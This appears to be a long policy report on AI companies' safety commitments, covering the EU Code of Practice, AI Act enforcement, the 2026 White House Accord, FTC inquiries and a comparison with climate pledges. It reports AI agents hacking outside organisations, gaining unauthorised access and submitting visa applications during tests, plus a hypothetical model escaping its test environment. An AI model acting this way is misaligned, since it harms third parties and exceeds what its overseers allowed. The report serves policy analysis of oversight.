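| Persuasion at OpenAI | Weakened | Removed from the main framework; the legal document covers manipulation without defined tiers |

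## Which US developers signed the EU Code of Practice, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU Code of Practice in 2025 and were still listed as signatories in September 2026, although both loosened their own safety frameworks. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were also still listed. xAI signed one of the code's three chapters, and Meta refused to sign. The code describes a way to comply with the EU AI Act, which applies to these companies whether they sign or not. So even though the Trump administration had opposed the code, the signatures aren't good evidence that company pledges can survive federal hostility.

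### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act has bound developers of new general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a critique from a US think tank, points out that the Act applies to any provider whose models reach users in the EU, including American companies.

Article 53 of the Act requires every such developer to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, Article 55 also requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

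The Act sets out these duties in general terms, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code, which it published on 10 July 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. This means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that their measures are good enough.

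The code also matters to companies that did not sign. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, regulators now measure all developers against the code.

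### What the three chapters require

The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. Both are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, takes a developer through roughly these steps:

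1. **Framework.** The developer writes a safety framework that sets levels of risk and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will use. It gives the AI Office a copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. **Risk assessment.** It tests the model for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. In most cases it also has to bring in independent evaluators.
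3. **Decision.** It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.
4. **Model report.** It sends the AI Office a report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The report is normally due before the release.
5. **Incident reports.** If something goes seriously wrong, it has two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

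The decision in the third step is close to a pause commitment. Anthropic has removed the pause commitment from its own policy, but as a signatory of the code it still promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, by criteria it writes itself. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the text "very outcome focused", which leaves companies some room to choose their methods. The main difference from a purely voluntary framework is that a regulator sees the reasoning and can demand the evidence behind it.

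### Who signed, and what they said

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 that April. The organisations no longer listed were mostly little known, and all six large American signatories remained.

Only seven of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 White House commitments are on the September list as full signatories: the six large American ones and Cohere, which is Canadian. Absence from the list does not always mean refusal. Palantir, for instance, mainly sells software platforms and may have little reason to sign. Meta, however, develops advanced models and announced that it would not sign.

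The companies explained themselves in 2025 as follows:

- **Anthropic** was the most enthusiastic. Anthropic wrote that the code showed how "flexible safety standards can both preserve innovation and enable broader AI deployment".
- **OpenAI** saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.
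- **Microsoft** said before signing that it wanted "to find a way to be supportive". Its president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.
- **Google** signed with reservations. Its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment" (*Google Will Sign EU's AI Code of Practice*).
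- **xAI** signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).
- **Meta** refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported.

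xAI's choice is surprising because its own safety framework is among the weakest. Yet safety was the one subject on which it accepted the European text. Google and xAI both complained about copyright, which affects what data they can use to train their models. Safety testing seems to have been a smaller obstacle for these two companies, perhaps because they were already doing some of it.

Kaplan had said in February 2025, five months before the final text, that Meta would not sign the version then under discussion, so its refusal was not a sudden reaction to the finished code. Trump's term had just begun, and Meta may have expected support from Washington. But the company had already complained about the EU's approach to general-purpose models, so its own interests could explain the decision.

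### American pressure on the EU

The campaign against the code began before the final version was published. In March 2025, European lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act worried that the Commission would water down its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). The following month, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The letter called the code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In June, five weeks before the Commission published the code, the Commerce Department assigned CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

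None of this seems to have deterred the companies. In May, an EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies were "very proactive", and that there was no sense "they are pulling back because of a change in the administration". The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but the signatures that summer supported the claim.

The companies had also worked to change the code. According to a report described by Euronews (2025), large developers had better access to the drafting than publishers, small businesses and campaign groups, whose part in workshops was mostly "emoji-based upvoting" of other people's questions. Companies give up less by signing a code they helped to soften, although the final version still includes terms that may burden them, such as independent evaluations and deadlines for reporting incidents.

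By 2026 the dispute had moved to trade:

- In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American technology companies. He did so a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.
- In July, US lawmakers urged him to investigate two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, under Section 301, a trade provision that can lead to tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).
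- Later that month he promised new tariffs in retaliation for a fine of about $1 billion on Google, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* adds that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

These threats were aimed at European governments and concerned taxes, competition and online platforms, not the AI Act's rules for models. The administration never told a company in these episodes to refuse the code or withdraw its signature. Such a demand would have been much harder to resist, and a company that depended on federal contracts might well have given in. Without it, the signatories could stay on good terms with both the administration and the EU, and a tariff on European goods would cost them very little.

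### What the EU postponed

The EU did soften the AI Act in 2026, but not in the part that the code covers. On 29 June the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus (Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out what changed for each part of the Act:

| Part of the Act | Status after the AI Omnibus |
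|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; AI Office can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Models already on the market before August 2025 | Developers have until 2 August 2027, as before |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Delayed to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Main rules for high-risk uses of AI | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
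| High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws cover | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

European companies had also asked for the delays, so American pressure does not fully explain them. In 2025 the Commission turned down a request from several of these companies, including Mistral, for a two-year delay. The amendments also did not delay the duties of model developers, which took effect on schedule for OpenAI, Google and Meta, the companies Washington most wanted to protect.

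The AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

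### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. She did not name the companies. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they were following the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none.

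If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and fine the company if it still does not answer. The AI Office prefers to hold what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers. This caution may partly reflect its size. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

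Signing the code has not protected companies from investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face hack in July. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

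Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That would leave a large gap, since developers run some of their most dangerous experiments before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face hack, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

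OpenAI did report it, but filed no report about an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also found that OpenAI had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

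The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but doesn't clearly define how serious they must be, so OpenAI may not have broken it. OpenAI's record still suggests that a signatory will interpret the reporting duty narrowly where it can. SB 53 has the same weakness, but the AI Office can at least ask OpenAI for its reasoning and fine it for refusing to answer.

### Commitment or compliance

The signatures arguably show private commitment. Companies had a choice, since Meta declined to sign and kept its access to the European market. The six American companies signed a year before anyone could fine them, and after the US government had called the code too burdensome. If Kaplan is right that the code goes far beyond the Act, they also accepted more than the law required. They were still signatories more than a year later, despite Washington's hostility towards European technology rules.

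The last point depends on how much the code adds to the Act. It probably adds some duties and explains others, although the Commission maintains that it only explains existing ones. Its five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach, for example, is stricter than the Act's "without undue delay", but a company that took much longer would risk breaking the Act too. A signatory gives up some freedom to argue about what the law means and gets more certainty in return.

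This makes the pledge cheaper to keep than an ordinary voluntary promise, because the company has to spend money on complying with the Act anyway. The only added cost is the difference between following the code and complying in some other way. If the code is the cheaper route, a company would keep following it even if no one cared about its reputation and no further regulation was likely. Most of the reasons the companies gave fit this explanation. OpenAI wanted to meet the rules and grow in Europe, and Google signed even though it thought the code could do harm.

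The *AI Safety Index* found that Meta and xAI, like the leading signatories, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta had refused to sign the code, yet it added provisions on loss of control, one of the code's four dangers. This suggests that signatures were not what changed companies' behaviour, although the comparison is imperfect because California's law was pushing the same companies in the same direction. Meta still received a lower grade than the three leading signatories, but it had trailed them before the code existed, so its refusal probably explains little of the gap.

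Anthropic dropped its pause commitment seven months after the code came out, and blamed competition and the US political climate. It decided to remain a signatory to the code despite the same pressures. Anthropic could drop a voluntary promise without breaking any law, but leaving the code would have made it harder to prove compliance with legal duties it would still have had.

On this evidence, the companies signed mostly because they could not avoid the AI Act, and most of them found the code the easiest way to comply. This still helps Americans somewhat, because the models these companies test for European regulators are largely the ones they sell at home, and Trump cannot revoke the AI Act by executive order. That benefit depends on the EU keeping its rules for models intact, and the EU has already shown with its rules for high-risk AI that it is willing to postpone parts of the Act.

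## New federal pressure and new pledges in 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required AI developers to report on their most powerful models. The Trump administration had let an earlier reporting requirement lapse and preferred companies to regulate themselves. But over the next eleven months, without new legislation, it arranged to test models before release, in effect forced one off the market, and signed a new set of safety pledges with six companies.

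### Testing before release

The testing agreements came first. Early in 2026, the Commerce Department announced that frontier developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount. CAISI began as Biden's AI Safety Institute and had kept its role in voluntary testing. The institute had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so the practice had outlasted Executive Order 14110 by more than a year, though it still depends on the developers' consent.

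The order Trump nearly signed in May would have built on these agreements. Under the leaked draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would run the classified tests that set the threshold. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government and "trusted partners" early access so they could find and patch software vulnerabilities before the public release. Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences, such as hiring more cybersecurity staff.

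Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, whose phone call derailed the signing, reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the review was worth having, but they concede that this could happen and that officials who choose the trusted partners could favour some companies over others.

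Trump's supporters disagreed about the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. Days before the planned ceremony, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

The version released on 2 June shortened the review window from 90 days to 30, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It kept the review voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

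A shorter window makes the review much less burdensome for developers and means the government has fewer models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, if every developer took part, the government would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. But the shorter window would also give it only a third as long to examine each model.

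The government did not publish the framework it wrote to carry out the order. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy makes the arrangement fragile, because a company could quietly stop taking part with little harm to its reputation if no one outside the government knew what it had agreed to do.

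### Restrictions on two models

The June order left developers free to release their models, but that same month the government issued an export-control directive that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also faced limits, but both restrictions were temporary.

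While it lasted, the directive was a much heavier intervention than section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on their models but never to withhold one. It was also harder to prepare for. Under Biden's order, a developer could use the threshold to determine in advance whether it had to report, but no published rule specified what would lead the government to act against Anthropic's Fable 5.

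Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of something like this in May. They argued that without an orderly process for reviewing models, a White House under pressure would improvise one, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Once officials lifted the restrictions, developers had no new standing duty to follow.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer, several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit to tests and outside reviews. The United States did not join them, nor did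 Britain, China, France or Russia, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (AFP, 2026).

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead, and a company leader seems to have been its main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, so the Accord is a fair guide to what the company will accept when it helps write the terms.

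On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a document that the White House calls both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day.

The text is less than 400 words long. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

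1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
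4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

Suppose a model finds a way out of its test environment during a hacking test. The company's monitoring should detect and block the attempt. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should find out why and have it fixed. The outside auditor should later assess whether the repaired system works, and the board committee should hear about all of it. But the company does not have to tell the public, and none of these people has to stop the model's training or release.

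Everything after the first layer also depends on whether senior managers listen. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. A board committee could help by letting worried staff and auditors bypass the executives.

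#### Who signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. More than 30 people sat at the table, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, whose companies did not sign.

Microsoft's absence is more conspicuous because it is developing its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice, so a general dislike of safety pledges probably doesn't explain their decision. For now, the Accord covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not Microsoft's own.

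#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. Nor did Trump present it as a last chance to avoid regulation. Rugaber and colleagues report that earlier the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and ruled out support for "guardrails". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

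The executives were cautious about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said they had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Sacks was much more enthusiastic and compared the meeting to the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where 44 countries discussed how to organise the postwar world economy. In May he had helped stop an order that would have given the government a voluntary role in reviewing models, and the Accord did not give it that role either.

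### The December deadlines

Trump had said he would name a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the resulting task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October.

The task force quickly went beyond the text of the Accord, telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Such an instruction carries more weight than a promise among companies, because the government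 had already shown in June that it could act against a particular model. But it lacks the fixed deadlines and fines of the state laws.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal safety team |
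| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee for a compliance review |

The dates make it much easier to tell whether companies are keeping their pledges. By early January, for example, anyone will be able to ask Nvidia who its auditor is, and a refusal would be some evidence that it hasn't kept its pledge.

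The tasks, however, are fairly easy. A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, since auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board review is only an aim. Some companies were already doing part of what the Accord covers, so they may be able to form a safety team by doing little more than renaming an existing one. Harder tests will come when an auditor has reported and a company has to decide what to do about the findings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", and the new deadlines did not make it binding.

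### How the Accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| Subject | 2023 White House commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies | Six companies, five of which also made the 2023 commitments |
| Tests for dangers | Internal and outside red-teaming, including for bias | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards and best practices |
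| Security of model weights | Protect them against hackers and insiders | No specific term |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Yes | No |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Yes | No |
| Public reports on models | Yes | No; auditors report to a board committee |
| Research on societal risks | Yes | No |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Yes | No |
| Checks on the company's controls | No | Internal team and outside auditor |
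| Board oversight | No | Independent committee |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; five agreed in December |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end date |
| Promise to pause | No | No |

The Accord covers far fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments. Only red-teaming and information sharing have rough counterparts in it, and the one for information sharing is weak because companies can discuss best practices without telling anyone about a newly discovered danger. Eleven of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments have not signed the Accord, and xAI is the only signatory that had not made them.

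The Accord addresses the lack of any monitoring, which Wang and colleagues found to be the main design flaw in the 2023 commitments. Models that developers were still testing caused the incidents of 2026, and the Accord asks for controls during training as well as after release.

The Accord does less for outsiders, since the auditors report to directors, who may keep the findings private. This matters less because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

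The companies intended the 2023 commitments to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. In the Accord, they acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, but commit to the steps regardless. On a plain reading, the new promises would therefore survive a federal law. They also leave the 2023 commitments in place, because a voluntary agreement is not the kind of regulation that would end them.

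### The FTC inquiry and deception law

The Accord is still legally relevant even though it has no penalties. In the summer of 2026, the FTC began investigating AI companies under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These investigations do not establish that any company broke the law.

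Deception law can make a voluntary promise enforceable because it regulates what a company tells people. No federal law requires Google to hire a safety auditor, but if Google misled customers by saying that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could bring a case without proving that Google intended to deceive them.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order that requires the company to change its behavior, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement turned a promise Facebook had made voluntarily into a legal duty, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

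Such a case is harder to bring over a broken AI safety promise, because a company that signs the Accord and later changes its mind can argue that it meant what it said at the time. The December deadlines are more useful to the FTC because it can check whether a company has an auditor. The FTC may also find it easier to show that customers cared about an audit than about the security of model weights, since a bank choosing a supplier may well ask for an audit report. If the report is misleading, the bank has relied on it.

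Deception law still gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes nothing about its audits has made no claim about them that could mislead anyone. The president also appoints the FTC's leaders, and new leaders can give such cases lower priority.

After signing the Accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the FTC. Duball considers the omission notable, but Trump was talking about bad actors, and the FTC confirmed its inquiry about two weeks later.

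Private lawsuits could also enforce some of what the Accord asks for. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack claim that OpenAI broke a California law against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that it is no defence that the company's models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors before its shares went on sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts accept such claims, companies will have a reason to maintain the first layer of the Accord whatever the White House does.

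### Support and criticism

Supporters value the Accord mainly because it asks for outside checks without slowing the industry down. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in making models safer. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left questions unanswered. Zuckerberg defended the Accord more modestly, saying it was not "the only thing that we will ever do" but something the whole industry could agree to.

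Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI treat safety very differently, so a common minimum could improve safety at the weakest companies even if it adds nothing at the strongest. It could also ease competitive pressure a little, because a company that pays for an audit knows that five rivals have promised to do the same.

Critics reply that no one can force companies to comply. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He considered the audit the Accord's strongest tool but pointed out that it would not prevent incidents. Yet he also thought companies could not ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought nothing could replace legal liability and regulation, because the public bears much of the harm when developers race.

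#### Who audits the auditors

The Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer hires a firm to assess its safety controls and agrees with it on a narrow set of tests. The firm finds no problems and writes a favourable report. Customers may read this as approval of the whole system, although the firm never examined the most serious risks. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it has in effect assessed its own work.

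Avani Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties to the developer, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. Desai also wants their reports to state what they left out. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring it customers, but the argument is sound. Fortune had made a similar complaint about the 2023 commitments the day they came out, and three years later the companies and the White House still had not specified who was qualified to check them.

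Under the Accord the company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, which makes the problem worse by creating the same conflict of interest as Illinois's audit law. Few firms also have both kinds of skill needed to audit a frontier model. AI specialists know how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while traditional auditors know how to test a company's controls and evidence. The professional body for American accountants has begun to offer a combined assessment with an AI certification company, including new technical tests every quarter, but it is aimed at AI agents in general rather than frontier developers.

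Even an honest and competent auditor may achieve little. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include common standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The Accord covers the duty to fix faults only inside the company, where the board committee is supposed to see that managers act.

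Several signatories had already publicly proposed stricter rules than the ones they signed at the White House, including on audits. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that the United States set up a body to test frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is private, but it can fine or expel the brokers it oversees, and a federal regulator supervises it. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, and OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to let such evaluators in.

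## What happened to climate, ESG and diversity pledges after the 2024 election

Like AI developers, many other large American companies had to decide what to do with old promises when Trump returned to office. They had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions or to recruit more women and members of racial minorities. Such promises are often grouped under ESG (environmental, social and governance), the criteria that some investors and managers use alongside financial results to judge a company. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes belong to the social part.

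The federal government and several Republican-led states turned against corporate climate and diversity pledges. Companies left climate groups but mostly kept their own climate targets. They retreated further on diversity, removing mentions of it from public documents and ending some of their diversity practices.

### The climate alliances

Most of a bank's effect on the climate comes from the businesses it lends to. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with UN backing, therefore promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Net zero means that people remove at least as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

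The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, before Trump took office. The Daily Climate's *Major U.S. banks drop out of climate pledge, raising calls for regulation* lists them as Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, and reports that they had faced pressure from conservative lawmakers. The alliance still had 134 members in 44 countries, but only three were American, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The exits then spread to Canada, according to ESG Dive (2025).

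On 27 August 2025, the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing it with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme behind the alliance. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Banks can still use its guidance on setting targets, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for firms that invest other people's money, survived by dropping the central commitment in its pledge. It had more than 325 members in 2024, according to Net Zero Investor. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. That October, Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported that members would no longer have to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050. The initiative relaunched in February 2026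 with more than 250 signatories, who choose their own targets and report on them every year (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026).

The American firms T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management signed up to the revived net zero alliance through their European and UK entities, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). This presumably let them satisfy European clients without making the same promise at home.

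Morse argues in *The net-zero mirage* that banks' exits from the banking alliance reveal little about how they are handling the shift away from fossil fuels. The alliance could not enforce its terms, and critics considered it lenient on fossil fuel lending, so leaving may have changed little about what some members did.

But banks' own policies weakened too. Wells Fargo became the first major US bank to abandon its 2050 climate goal. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a study of 36 large banks worldwide, found that they had become less ambitious on climate over the previous three years and that some had cancelled targets. Politics cannot fully explain this, because target-setting had peaked in 2022 and 2023, before the election.

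### Companies' own climate targets

Most net-zero targets outside finance stayed in place. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 64% of 1,957 listed companies worldwide had net-zero targets. Among American companies, the share fell only from 52% to 51% in a year. The year before, Net Zero Climate had reported a 9% rise in the number of US companies with targets.

A company can weaken a target without dropping it, for example by relaxing a milestone or counting fewer of its emissions. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, according to a close review by the tracker. Most of the negative changes had come since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. Both industries had attracted political attention, but an oil company would also have to change its main business to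 reach net zero, so cost may explain the pattern about as well as political pressure does.

The consultancy PwC was more optimistic. Its *Third Annual State of Decarbonization Report* found that 82% of companies had maintained or raised their climate ambitions, and that 69% were on track to meet their targets for emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, up from 67% a year earlier. But PwC sells advice on cutting emissions, and its sample includes only companies that disclose their data, so a company that stopped disclosing would drop out. One of the report's charts also shows that the share of companies raising their ambitions fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, while the share lowering them rose only from 16% to 18%.

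Companies often revised their climate targets before 2025. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) describes a Harvard database of targets from 2000 to 2024. Of the companies in it that had announced an emissions target, 83% revised it before the target year. A revision can make a target stricter, so this figure is not a failure rate. Because revisions were already common, a list of targets weakened since the election is poor evidence, by itself, that the election weakened them. The same caution applies to AI safety frameworks, which companies always expected to update.

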